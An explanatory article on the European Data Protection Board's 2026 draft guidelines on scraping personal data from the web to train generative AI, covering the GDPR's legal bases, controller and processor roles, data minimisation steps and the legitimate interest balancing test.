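# The European Data Protection Board's draft rules on scraping the web for AI training

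## What the EDPB published and how far it binds

Web scraping is the automated copying of information from websites. Developers of generative AI (software that learns patterns from existing material and produces new text, images or sound) scrape the web to gather the very large sets of examples they train their models on. Much of that material is about people. Scrapers that copy news sites, forums, blogs and public registers collect names, photographs, contact details and opinions, usually without those people's knowledge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, applies to this collection.

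In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body in which national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, published a four-page summary for AI developers who scrape the web. The board expects them to work out which personal data they need before they start, and to avoid some websites, including those whose users are mainly minors and those that block scrapers. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, the summary addresses its reader as "you (AI developer)" and keeps the checklists of a longer text but leaves out its legal reasoning.

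The longer text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a 22-page draft that the board adopted on 7 July 2026. The summary adds no rules to the draft. On the summary's last page, the board calls it "a simplified overview" and refers readers to the full text for explanations and examples, so readers need the July draft wherever a condition or an exception matters. The summary still gives some indication of which parts of the draft the board regards as practical instructions, and Rijo reads it that way.

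In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, its first major statement on AI models and personal data. Two days later, Euronews (2024) reported that guidelines on web scraping would follow. law.co.il's *EDPB Adopts 2026–2027 Work Program* (2026) lists them among the board's plans for those years, alongside guidelines on generative AI and on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that before July 2026 there was no specific EU-wide guidance on how to reconcile scraping with the GDPR.

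### What guidelines can and cannot do

National authorities do most of the GDPR enforcement. They investigate complaints, order companies to change their practices, and issue fines. The head of one authority from each member state sits on the EDPB, together with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The board exists largely so that authorities in different countries interpret the law the same way.

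When authorities disagree over a particular case, the EDPB can take a decision that binds them. Guidelines have less force. At the head of the scraping draft, the EDPB cites Article 70(1)(e) of the GDPR, which lets it issue guidelines, recommendations and best practices to encourage consistent application of the law. Guidelines explain to national authorities and companies how the board reads the GDPR. They cannot add a duty that the GDPR does not contain, and no court has to follow them.

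To fine a developer for scraping a site that clearly refuses scrapers, an authority would have to show a breach of the GDPR itself, because breaking the guidelines is not an offence. It could argue, for example, that the developer collected more personal data than its purpose required, and it would cite the guidelines in support. The developer could then challenge the authority's reading in a national court. That court could refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR is final.

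The board adjusts its guidance to that court's rulings. On the same day as the scraping draft, it adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation. The law firm Hunton points out that these reflect a September 2025 judgment (*EDPS v SRB*) on what counts as personal data when one organisation passes pseudonymised records to another. A future judgment could likewise make the scraping guidelines outdated.

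Guidelines carry more weight in practice than their legal status suggests. The people who agree the text run the authorities that will later enforce the law, so an authority that ignored the board's reading would be departing from a position it had helped to shape. Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner (IDPC) passed the July announcement on to the public within two days, in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). Digital Magazin's *EDPB KI-Standards* describes the board's earlier texts on AI as not binding in the way a law is, but in effect the standard authorities will use in their checks. That is a trade magazine's judgment and has no legal authority, but it fits the way lawyers are treating the scraping draft. Baker McKenzie already advises organisations that train AI on scraped data to prepare for heightened expectations about data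 minimisation, transparency and accountability.

National authorities may not enforce the board's guidance uniformly. When the board adopted its 2024 opinion, Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights network EDRi told Euronews that the broad discretion it left to national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement. The scraping draft also leaves them much discretion, since the board repeatedly calls for case-by-case analysis. The board seems aware that interpretations differ, because in June 2026 it opened a form through which companies and others can report differences between national positions, or between a national position and the board's. According to the announcement, which the certification scheme Europrivacy carries on the same page as its *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, the board will not answer individual reports but will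 compile them and discuss them at a high level.

The board also cannot settle some of the questions in the draft. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for being candid about three limits: a controller may not know what it has collected, a trained model cannot easily unlearn, and other authorities and courts are responsible for parts of the legal assessment. Copyright seems to be an example of the third limit. In one worked example, the EDPB credits a developer for excluding protected works whose owners have objected to data mining, but a data protection authority would not normally decide whether such an objection was valid under copyright law.

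Finally, the EU's legislators are trying to change the GDPR itself. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on a reform package known as the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that, under this position, the law would clarify when organisations have a lawful basis for using personal data for AI. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position in late November. White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* reports that Gwendal Le Grand, deputy head of the EDPB's secretariat, presented the guidelines as help for companies both before and after the reform. However, if the reform rewrites the relevant articles, the new articles will prevail over any conflicting parts of the guidelines.

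### The GDPR terms behind the draft

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name, a picture or an email address identifies someone directly. Other information identifies someone indirectly if somebody could link it to that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. For example, if someone posts on a forum under a nickname and mentions being the only vet in a small town, a search engine would probably turn up their name in a minute. The post is personal data even though anyone can read it, because the GDPR still applies to published information. If a dataset mixes personal data with other material, as nearly every scraped dataset does, the GDPR applies to the personal part.

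The law regulates the *processing* of such data, a broad term that includes collecting, storing, organising and retrieving. Copying the vet's post to a disk counts as processing, even if a program does it and nobody looks at the post.

The *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and it has the main legal responsibility for that processing. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. If an AI company hires a scraping firm and tells it in writing which sources and kinds of data to collect, the AI company will generally be the controller and the firm may be only a processor.

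*Data minimisation* is the principle that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. It rules out collecting personal data that a developer does not need for the model, and the EDPB wants the developer to assess that need before scraping begins. The EDPB says expressly that the principle does not prohibit training a model on large volumes of data.

A *legal basis* is one of the six grounds for processing personal data in Article 6 of the GDPR. A controller must have at least one before it processes any personal data. Consent is one ground, but private developers who scrape more often rely on legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. It does require a three-part test that includes weighing the developer's interest against the rights of the people in the data. Data minimisation is a separate requirement that controllers must meet in addition to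 having a legal basis.

### How scraping works, as the EDPB describes it

The board divides scraping into four stages. The example used here is a hypothetical developer who wants a model that answers questions about home repairs.

| Stage | What happens | In the home-repair case |
|---|---|---|
| Defining criteria | The developer chooses sources and decides what to exclude | Repair forums and manuals in German go in, and sites that refuse scraping stay out |
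| Extraction | The scraper copies data from the chosen sources to a storage location | Copies of forum threads arrive on the developer's servers |
| Cleaning | The developer removes duplicates, stray web code and unneeded data, and makes formats uniform | Repeated posts disappear and all dates take the same form |
| Structuring and storing | The developer drops low-quality content and puts the rest into a usable format | Spam goes, and questions sit next to their answers |

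The GDPR can apply at every stage after the first, since extracting, cleaning, structuring and storing material are all forms of processing when it includes personal data. The board therefore puts weight on the criteria, because by the end of extraction the developer has already collected whatever was on the page. Deleting a forum user's home phone number during cleaning is the sort of step the board wants developers to take, but it does not undo the collection.

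How much the criteria achieve depends on how narrow they are, and the EDPB distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping. In targeted scraping, the developer limits what to collect, for instance to addresses ending in europa.eu, pages in a certain language, or pages on a certain topic. In untargeted scraping, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically and follows their links) starts from a list of addresses, adds the links it finds on those pages to the list, and repeats the process with the new pages. A short list can grow until it covers a large part of the internet. The board worries that the controller then has little idea whose data it holds or what the data are.

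The same crawler can do targeted or untargeted scraping, because the distinction depends on how restrictive the collection is, not on the software. It is also a matter of degree. Under untargeted scraping, the board mentions a crawler that follows every link within the EDPB's own website. That is, if anything, narrower than "all URLs ending in europa.eu", which the board gives as an example of targeted scraping. A developer would do better to ask how well it can predict what its crawler will collect than to argue over the label.

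The draft also distinguishes between static and dynamic content. Static content, such as the text of a blog post, is in the page's code, so a scraper can read it by fetching the page. Dynamic content appears in response to something the visitor does, such as comments that load as the visitor scrolls down. To collect it, a scraper has to render the page and imitate a human visitor. Most sites contain both kinds. They also change their structure often, so a scraper may need regular checks and updates to keep working correctly.

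### The six steps before collection

In paragraph 37 of the draft the board lists what the controller should do before it collects anything:

1. Consider using synthetic data, meaning artificially generated data, instead of personal data.
2. Define precise collection criteria.
3. Map the data and draw up an inventory of them.
4. Apply filters that keep out categories of data the model does not need, such as bank transactions or location data, if it is possible to sort them out.
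5. Exclude categories of website that by their structure contain data about vulnerable people or certain sensitive data, for example social networks whose users are mainly minors.
6. Exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures, such as a robots.txt file (in which a site tells crawlers which pages they may fetch), a similar ai.txt file, or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

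A separate list covers measures during and after collection, such as filtering out telephone numbers by their format.

The board's wording varies on how firm the six steps are. In paragraph 37, it writes that the controller "should" take them, although the first step is only to consider something. In the executive summary, it writes that the controller should implement measures to minimise data, and that these "could be" the ones on the list. A developer might conclude from the softer wording that it can choose among the steps. That reading has some merit, because the binding rule is the GDPR's minimisation principle, and a developer who satisfied the principle in some other way would have complied with the law.

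Relying on that conclusion would still be risky. The board lists precise criteria, filters and the exclusion of minors' sites again in the minimum it expects from a developer who wants lenient treatment after accidentally collecting health data or other specially protected information. That minimum omits the sixth step, but the board considers it in the balancing test for legitimate interest, where it says that people who know a site blocks scrapers are less likely to expect anyone to scrape their data from it. A developer who skips the step therefore weakens its claim to legitimate interest as well as its case on minimisation.

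### Who and what the draft covers

The board wrote the guidelines for private organisations that scrape personal data from outside sources to train generative AI. They cover developers that scrape the data themselves, hire another party to do it, or obtain a dataset that somebody else has scraped. They apply both to training new models and to fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. Rijo thinks the inclusion of fine-tuning matters because many companies that fine-tune never build a large model of their own. Rijo's examples are agencies, advertising technology vendors, and publishers that adapt a model to their own content.

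The draft does not cover scraping by public bodies because, the board says, private ones do most of it. It also leaves out the role of data brokers who scrape and hold datasets for others without intending to train a model themselves, although it covers developers who obtain such datasets. It does not address an organisation's use of its own personal data either, so a social network that trains a model on its users' posts would have to look elsewhere for guidance. The EDPB adds that data protection law still applies in all these situations.

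### Where the text stands

The draft is dated 7 July 2026. Some summaries, including Hunton's, say it was adopted on 8 July, the date of the press release and the first day for public comments. The agenda for the EDPB's *122nd Plenary meeting* lists the scraping guidelines for discussion with a view to adoption, after the anonymisation guidelines.

The consultation ran until 30 October 2026. The cover of the four-page summary gives the date only as "October 2026", but Rijo found a creation date of 12 October in the file's metadata. People who first heard of the draft through the summary therefore had less than three weeks left to comment.

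The EDPB had not published a final version of the guidelines by early December 2026. In mid-November its consultation page still offered only version 1 and a summary. The board's announcements after its November plenary dealt with other subjects. On 11 November it reported on data transfers to South Korea and on rules for processors within corporate groups, and on 13 November it reported on contract clauses for passing personal data onward. The next plenary is scheduled for 15 and 16 December, according to the calendar the EDPB had published by June.

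The EDPB took comments on its blockchain guidelines until 9 June 2025 and adopted the final version thirteen months later, in July 2026. At the same pace, it would adopt the final scraping guidelines at the end of November 2027. That estimate rests on a single precedent, and the board may well move faster on AI. The consultation may still change the draft's details, but the GDPR already applies to developers' scraping.

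## Working out who is responsible for the scraping

Nearly all the duties in the draft fall on the controller, so a company first has to know whether it is one. The EDPB says in paragraphs 16 to 20 that this depends on the facts of each case. Running the scraper doesn't always make a company the controller, and a company that never runs one may still be a controller.

Most of the reasoning behind those paragraphs is in the EDPB's earlier *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020). Under those guidelines, a company's role depends on what it actually does, so companies cannot negotiate it. If a contract calls a firm a processor but the firm decides why and how to use the data, it is a controller. The contract is still useful evidence, and an authority can follow it if there is no reason to doubt it.

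### Three questions that settle the role

The party that decides to scrape, and for what purpose, is a controller even if it never sees the data or wrongly believes that none of it is personal. In one of the board's examples, a company hires a market researcher, tells it what to ask consumers, and receives only statistics. The company is still the controller. In a variant, the researcher has already gathered the answers by its own method and supplies just the statistics, so the researcher is the only controller.

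Responsibility depends partly on who chose the sources and the categories of data. The board reserves decisions about the "essential means" of processing for the controller. These include which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who gets access. A processor can make more practical choices, such as which software to use. A scraping firm that writes its own crawler can therefore remain a processor, but one that decides for itself which forums to copy probably cannot. The law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* is too strict in describing the processor as a scraper with "no independent decision-making".

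The French data protection authority, the CNIL, seems to draw the line elsewhere. Its *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers* lists hardware, software and their security among the essential means. Read literally, that would make almost any firm that chooses its own crawler a controller. The CNIL can hardly intend this, since it accepts on the same page that a service provider can build a dataset on a developer's instructions. A developer working with a French supplier could still avoid the argument by approving the main tools in the contract.

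A processor holds scraped data only for its client, and must delete or return the data when the work ends. A firm that may keep the dataset and sell it to others has its own purpose for the data, so it is not acting only as a processor.

For the arrangements that the EDPB discusses in the draft, the questions give these answers:

| Arrangement | Who chose the purpose | Who chose sources and categories | Who may reuse the data | Roles |
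|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer scrapes for itself | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer is the controller |
| Developer hires a scraper | Developer | Developer, in documented instructions | Developer only | Developer is the controller, scraper is a processor |
| Developer reuses a finished dataset | Scraper for the collection, developer for the training | Scraper | Each for its own purposes | Two separate controllers |
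| Two organisations decide together | Both | Both | Both, as they agree | Joint controllers |

### What each party has to do

A developer that scrapes for itself is responsible for everything: the legal basis, the limits on collection, the information it gives people, and the records that prove all this. The EDPB doesn't devote a paragraph to this case, presumably because it is obvious. The CNIL gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot's language model on publicly available web data. It also treats a company as a controller if the company fine-tunes someone else's model for its own purpose with a dataset it compiled.

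A developer that hires another firm to scrape for it keeps most of the responsibility. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh warns companies that a scraping vendor's direct duties under the GDPR may be narrower, and less comforting, than they had thought. The developer must choose a vendor that offers sufficient guarantees and sign a binding written contract. The vendor must follow the developer's instructions, keep the data secure, help the developer answer people's requests, and submit to audits. An authority can fine the vendor for breaking its own obligations.

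The written instructions on sources and categories of data cover much the same decisions as the developer's collection criteria. A developer that orders "a few million posts about plumbing" and leaves the rest to the supplier makes it doubtful that the supplier is a processor, and skips its own assessment of what the model needs. CNIL's *AI system development* similarly treats a supplier that builds a whole AI system as a controller if the customer sets only a goal and the supplier designs the system.

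When a developer uses a dataset that another company has already scraped, each is in principle responsible for its own processing, the scraper for the collection and the developer for the training. The scraper is not normally responsible for what the developer does later. The developer needs its own legal basis before reusing the data. The EDPB admits that the developer may struggle to find out whose data it has obtained, but says it must still be able to demonstrate compliance.

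Joint control is the least familiar arrangement, and the board illustrates it in Example 1. Two organisations decide together to develop an AI model and jointly set the criteria for collecting the data. One scrapes the web and builds the datasets, and the other uses them to develop the model. They are jointly responsible for both the scraping and the development, even though each carries out only one of them.

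Joint controllers must agree openly on who performs which duty, and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. Each controller needs a legal basis. Suppose the two organisations in Example 1 agree that the scraper will handle deletion requests. A forum user can still send a request to the model's developer, which cannot refuse it because of that agreement. The agreement does not bind the authorities either. The two organisations may carry different degrees of responsibility, depending on what each did.

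Example 1 is an easy case because the parties took a common decision. In the EDPB's older guidelines, joint control can also arise from separate decisions that complement each other, if the processing would not be possible without both parties. Payment for a service doesn't create joint control, and mutual benefit alone doesn't either. But a scraper that redesigns its collection around one developer's model, and keeps the right to sell the result elsewhere, could become a joint controller for the collection even if the contract describes the two as independent businesses.

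### A supplier that resells the dataset

Suppose the developer of the home-repair model hires a supplier to scrape thirty German repair forums. The contract names the forums and requires the supplier to copy questions and answers but no user profiles, and to delete its own copies after delivery. The supplier delivers the dataset in March but keeps a copy, which it sells in June to a company building a voice assistant for hardware shops.

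The supplier was a processor until delivery. When it kept the copy for its own business, it went beyond its instructions and became a controller for the storage and the sale. This infringed the GDPR, and the supplier now needs its own legal basis and must inform the forum users. It remains a processor for the original job, because roles are determined separately for each operation. The voice-assistant company is a controller for its own use of the data. The home-repair developer is not a controller for the sale, because it did not decide on it, but an authority might well ask how it chose the supplier and whether it checked that the copies had been deleted.

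The supplier could have asked the developer for permission to reuse the data. The CNIL issued guidance on such requests in January 2022, and Cooley's *France issues processor guidelines on reusing personal data* says the original controller is mainly responsible for meeting the requirements. The home-repair developer would have to assess, case by case, whether the new purpose is compatible with the one for which it had the data collected. Hunton's *CNIL Published Guidelines on Re-Use of Personal Data by Data Processors* adds that the people concerned must have a chance to object, though the contract can make the supplier responsible for offering it. A general permission to resell the data to anyone would probably fail the compatibility test, since the developer would have no definite purpose to assess.

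The supplier also could not easily avoid responsibility by claiming that it had sold only anonymised data. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, a processor has to adopt its client's view of whether anyone is identifiable. If the home-repair developer can still link the posts to forum users, the posts are personal data for the supplier too, even if the supplier could not identify anyone. *Privacy Corner* calls this hard to follow, because the same records could be anonymous data for an independent controller that received them.

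### What to ask for before using a scraped dataset

Sidley advises companies that acquire datasets to consider checking how the supplier obtained them. France's CNIL gives the most detailed advice on how to do that. In *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), it does not expect a company that downloads a public dataset to audit the dataset's compliance with every rule. But the company must refuse a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, such as one from a data leak. Using such a dataset can also be a criminal offence in France.

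The CNIL recommends checking that the dataset's description names its source, that no authority or court has publicly ordered the dataset's deletion or banned its further use, and that the documentation leaves no clear doubt that the dataset is lawful. If the dataset contains health data, political opinions, criminal records or similar information, the company should make additional checks. These checks apply even to datasets created outside the reach of European law.

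A buyer has less excuse for ignorance than someone who downloads a free file, because it can put questions to the seller. The CNIL recommends a contract that covers:

- the source of the data, the context of collection and the seller's legal basis;
- the seller's data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people), if there is one;
- what the seller told the people concerned, especially about the purpose and the recipients;
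- any guarantees that the seller may lawfully share the data.

The GDPR doesn't expressly require such a contract, and signing one is not always enough. For example, a buyer that wants to rely on consent the seller obtained must be able to prove that consent, and a clause in which the seller promises to have obtained it is not sufficient proof.

The CNIL wrote this advice two years before the EDPB's draft. A buyer could also use the six steps before collection to decide what else to request, such as the collection criteria, the inventory of the data, the filters the seller applied, and the kinds of website it left out. The buyer should also ask for the collection dates, which it will need if a site has since begun to refuse scrapers. Without these records, the buyer would have to inspect and filter the dataset itself before training, and might reasonably decide to buy a different one.

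The CNIL accepts that a company may use a dataset even if the seller broke the law in minor ways, provided that the company's own use complies with the GDPR.

### Companies that deploy someone else's model

Some companies use a model that another company trained, without scraping data or buying a dataset themselves. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) states that if the developer trained the model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the company that deploys it is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. Authorities should consider whether that company appropriately assessed how the developer had obtained the data, and whether it checked for any finding against the developer by an authority or court.

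How thorough the assessment must be depends partly on the risks to the people whose data went into the model. A public chatbot that answers questions about named individuals would presumably need closer assessment than a tool that sorts a company's invoices. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to sign a declaration that covers compliance with data protection law, but the board does not regard it as conclusive. If the deploying company relies on legitimate interest, the developer's breach also counts in the balancing test.

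The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) tells clients that companies deploying AI can face enforcement action if they fail to make this assessment. The board was less blunt and asked authorities to judge each case on its facts. But the advice is sound, because a company that never asked how its supplier trained the model would have little to show an authority. If the model is truly anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the developer's earlier breach should not affect that use. The supplier's word is not enough to establish that the model is anonymous.

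### The objection about data brokers

On the last day of the consultation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, objected that the draft excludes data brokers that do not train models themselves. These brokers often scrape enormous datasets and sell them for many purposes. EPIC argues that many of the safeguards meant to precede scraping, such as defining what to collect and assessing the risks, will therefore not be applied.

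The exclusion is in one respect wider than EPIC suggests. As paragraph 4 is worded, the exclusion depends only on whether the broker intends to train models *itself*, so a broker that scrapes forums specifically to sell the posts to AI developers is also outside the guidelines. EPIC describes the exclusion as covering datasets that their makers did not explicitly intend for AI training at the outset.

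The exclusion does not exempt such a broker from the GDPR, and guidelines cannot create exemptions. A broker that chooses what to scrape and sells the result is a controller and has a controller's duties on legal basis, data minimisation and informing people. A data protection authority could act against it without citing the scraping guidelines.

EPIC is still right about a practical problem. Minimisation depends on the purpose, and a broker that plans to sell to any interested buyer has no particular model to help it judge what data is necessary. The developer that buys the dataset can only filter the data or refuse the purchase. The EDPB could narrow this gap in the final version by extending the steps before collection to brokers that sell to AI developers.

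## Testing whether legitimate interest can justify the scraping

The EDPB considers other legal bases generally less likely than legitimate interest to fit scraping by private developers. The home-repair developer, for instance, has no contract with the forum users and no legal duty to train a chatbot.

### Why developers can't rely on consent

Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific, informed and clearly expressed. The home-repair developer would have to find out who is behind each nickname on thirty forums, write to all of them, and leave out everyone who didn't answer. The EDPB considers this unrealistic (paragraph 44), because organisations that scrape have no direct relationship with the people in the data and most probably cannot identify them all. Even if the developer managed it, consent would be a fragile basis because people can always withdraw it, as the lawyer Wery (2026)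 points out in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*.

The EDPB says in paragraph 45 that publishing something where everyone can read it does not mean consenting to a company scraping it for a specific purpose, and that some people don't even know their data are online.

A missing robots.txt file is not consent either. The website's operator decides whether to have one, and the people who post there usually have no say, so its absence is not evidence of what they want. The board applies the same reasoning to a robots.txt file that exists but is not applicable, which presumably means one whose rules do not cover the developer's crawler. A missing file is not a legal basis, though it may help later, when the developer has to show what users could expect.

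### A lawful, precise and present interest

To rely on legitimate interest, the developer must meet three conditions, which come from the GDPR and the case law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), which the board adopted in final form on 10 November, explains them for every industry. The controller should assess the conditions and document the result before processing starts. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026), the board wants a separate written assessment for each purpose. If the home-repair developer also planned to mine the forum posts for sales forecasts, it would need a second assessment.

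The developer must first have a legitimate interest. An interest is the benefit a company hopes to gain, while a purpose is what it processes the data for. The home-repair developer's interest is in offering a chatbot that people will pay for, and its purpose is to train the model behind it. A commercial interest can qualify, but it must be lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time. Foley & Lardner gives an example of an interest that is too speculative, in which a newspaper keeps lapsed subscribers' details in case it someday launches a new magazine. A developer that scraped forums because the posts might be useful for some later product would have the same problem.

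The board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models lists three interests that may be legitimate, and its scraping draft repeats them: developing a conversational agent to assist users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. Developers of general-purpose models may not yet know how their models will be used. The board recommends that they describe the objective of the development, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

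That is a lenient reading of "precise", because a statement that a company is building a commercial model for outside customers would tell a forum user very little. Such a statement may meet the first condition, but it will probably not be enough for the balancing test. Foley & Lardner reports that citing "a commercial interest" is no longer enough, and that the assessment should explain how important the interest is and why. A trivial interest can justify only an insignificant impact on people, while more important interests can justify a greater impact with appropriate safeguards.

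### Whether the model needs the personal data

The second condition is necessity. The developer has to show that the processing would help it achieve its purpose, and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. In paragraph 52, the EDPB mentions narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data, and synthetic data as less intrusive methods.

Foley & Lardner describes the standard as strict necessity, so it isn't enough for the data to be useful. The home-repair developer needs explanations of how to fix a dripping tap, but it has no obvious need for the name of the person who asked, and no need at all for a parenting forum. If it scraped a wide part of the internet anyway, it would probably fail this test, and there would be no need to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it scraped. Synthetic data is a harder case. The developer could have a model write ten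 thousand artificial questions about taps, but if a chatbot trained on them gave clearly worse answers, the method would not be equally effective and the developer could reject it. A small trial comparing real and synthetic data would be better evidence than a claim in the assessment that real data is superior.

This condition restrains narrow projects more than broad ones. Almost any text might improve a general-purpose model, so its developer can more easily argue that nearly all of it is needed, even though the scraping affects far more people. The balancing test partly corrects for this, because large-scale collection counts against the developer.

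### Weighing the impact on people

The developer passes the balancing test only if the interests, rights and freedoms of the people in the data do not override its own interest.

The EDPB begins with people's interest in keeping control of their data. Someone who published a post for one purpose may find that a company has used it for another without asking. Large-scale, indiscriminate collection can also make people feel watched, so they censor themselves. The board connects this "chilling effect" to the danger that someone could use a model to identify people who meant to write anonymously, especially if the model can search the web. It also mentions profiling and deepfakes, which are artificial pictures, videos or speech that imitate real people.

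The type of data affects how much weight all this carries. Location and financial data reveal a lot about someone's private life, so they count for more than a post about home repairs, and data about minors needs particular attention. The number of people and the volume of data matter too. Since people rarely delete what they put online, a scraper may collect many years of someone's posts at once. The developer should also consider how likely the further consequences are, given the technical and organisational measures it has in place.

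The comparison should also include benefits. Wery regards this as one of the developments in the final guidelines on legitimate interest, and Foley & Lardner reports that both positive and negative consequences count. The aim is to avoid disproportionate impacts, not every impact. The home-repair developer could therefore point out that forum users may get quicker answers from the chatbot. That argument would be weaker for people the posts only mention, such as a plumber whose work someone complained about.

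### What people can reasonably expect

An unexpected use of data weighs more heavily than one people could foresee. The EDPB accepts that, after recent developments in generative AI, people may know that others can collect and reuse what they post. It does not accept that they expect this in every situation, for every purpose and for every kind of data. In paragraph 64 it tells developers to look at several features of the source and the person:

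- **The kind of site.** A social network, an online forum and a site for sharing datasets create different expectations.
- **Who published the data, and for whom.** People who made their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect that others will process them. An article on an open blog is more public than a post on a social network with restricted access.
- **The site's restrictions.** Barriers such as robots.txt or a CAPTCHA make scraping less expected, if people know about them.
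- **The person's position.** The board lists minors, public figures and people in particular positions, without spelling out how each counts. A minister would presumably expect wider reuse of a published speech than a teenager would of a holiday photo.
- **The relationship with the developer.** Usually there isn't one, though people may still know that third parties reuse public data.

Two worked examples show how a site's restrictions can affect what its users reasonably expect. In Example 4, someone uploads data to a freely accessible content-sharing platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The board concludes that users can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data to develop AI models. In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states on its site that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI models, and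 the board concludes that users cannot reasonably expect such scraping.

Both platforms inform their users, which makes the examples easier than most real cases. Many sites have a robots.txt file that their users have never heard of. Since paragraph 64 refers to what people are aware of, an unannounced file would seem to change their expectations less than the public refusal in Example 5. Still, a clear technical refusal also counts under data minimisation, whether or not users know about it.

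The EDPB says in paragraph 63 that informing people as the GDPR requires does not by itself make a use foreseeable, and Foley & Lardner expects that a line in a privacy policy will not justify an unexpected activity. In Example 4 the platform informs its users, but the board does not specify how prominently. Suppose a repair forum added a sentence about scraping to its terms in 2025. A user who last logged in in 2014 would probably not have seen it, so the developer would have a weaker case for scraping that user's posts than for scraping a post from last week. Even where people expect scraping, their expectations are only one part of the balancing test, and Example 4 does not settle the rest.

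### The voice tool that fails and the text model that passes

The EDPB applies the whole test in two further examples and reaches a firm result in one of them, Example 6. In that example, an organisation collects many voice recordings that are publicly available online to develop and market a tool that generates voices. It takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest.

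In Example 7, an organisation develops a system that generates text, and the board says that "the balancing test may generally be considered as met". The organisation does the following:

- It uses only freely accessible sources in which people have manifestly made the content public themselves.
- It leaves out copyright-protected works whose owners have objected to text and data mining.
- It limits how much the model memorises and repeats from its training data.
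- It restricts harmful output through technical or contractual measures.
- It helps people exercise their rights when it is possible to identify them again.
- It names its sources in a public privacy policy.

The material is public in both examples, so public availability does not decide the outcome. Safeguards clearly matter, but the two projects also differ in other ways. A voice tool can convincingly imitate a particular person, which is a more direct threat than most text models pose. The examples therefore don't show that a voice developer with the safeguards from Example 7 would pass, or that a text developer without safeguards would fail. A voice developer would probably also have to prevent customers from imitating real people without their permission.

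Few large training projects resemble Example 7. If the developer may use only content that people have manifestly made public themselves, it will have trouble with news reports, because journalists write about other people, and with forum threads in which one user describes another's divorce. The home-repair developer comes closer than most, but would still need to deal with posts about neighbours, landlords and tradespeople. Scraping that doesn't match the example can still be lawful, but the developer must justify the difference in its own assessment.

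The copyright condition is awkward for data protection authorities, which do not normally rule on copyright. National Law Review argues that they also lack the necessary evidence, such as licences and correspondence between a scraper and a website. For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act makes another body, the AI Office, responsible for supervising copyright opt-outs. A developer can avoid most disputes over this condition by respecting the opt-outs it finds.

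### Which safeguards count as extra

If people's interests override the developer's, the developer may be able to change the result by adding mitigating measures, which are safeguards that reduce the impact on people. In paragraph 65, the EDPB warns against confusing these with measures the law already requires. For example, the GDPR requires every controller to keep personal data secure, so a company can't count securing its training data as a mitigating measure for the forum users.

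Paragraph 66 contains a list of possible measures, which the board says is not exhaustive:

- leaving out publications that could expose people to abuse, prejudice or physical harm;
- leaving out certain kinds of data or particularly intrusive websites by default;
- leaving out data behind a login, and data that people do not realise is accessible;
- limiting the collection to certain periods;
- publicising the collection widely, with an up-to-date list of the scraped websites;
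- letting people object before collection, without the law requiring it;
- deleting or anonymising unnecessary personal data as soon as possible;
- replacing names and other direct identifiers with placeholders during training;
- reducing the risk that the model memorises or repeats personal data, or that attackers extract them, for example by removing duplicates from the training set.

The item on data that people do not realise is accessible covers cases where a social network may send more information, such as timestamps or access statistics, to a scraping service than to an ordinary user's browser. Users who look at their own page will not see this extra information. The board also has in mind online directories where anyone can look up a person's name and address.

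The list mixes extra measures with existing duties. Deleting unnecessary data is already part of data minimisation, and the EDPB says that leaving out certain sources is important for complying with that principle. A right to object before collection is more clearly an extra measure, because the GDPR's ordinary right to object depends on the person's particular situation. Foley & Lardner cites an unconditional opt-out of this kind as an example of going beyond the law. A developer that relies on paragraph 66 should therefore check whether the law already requires each measure.

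### What changed in the final guidelines on legitimate interest

The scraping draft cites the October 2024 version of Guidelines 1/2024 because the board had not yet adopted the final one. Most of the points it takes from that version still hold. The three conditions and the distinction between an interest and a purpose are unchanged. The board still asks whether a less intrusive method would work just as effectively, and still says that informing people does not by itself shape what they can expect.

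Wery considers the final version softer because safeguards that the GDPR already requires must now be included in the balancing test. Foley & Lardner describes the treatment of these safeguards as stricter, under the heading that they "no longer earn extra credit". The two readings are compatible. The assessment assumes that the company complies fully with the GDPR, so required security measures lower the expected harm from the start. If the balance still goes against the company, only measures beyond what the law requires can change the outcome, and the company must be able to show how they do so.

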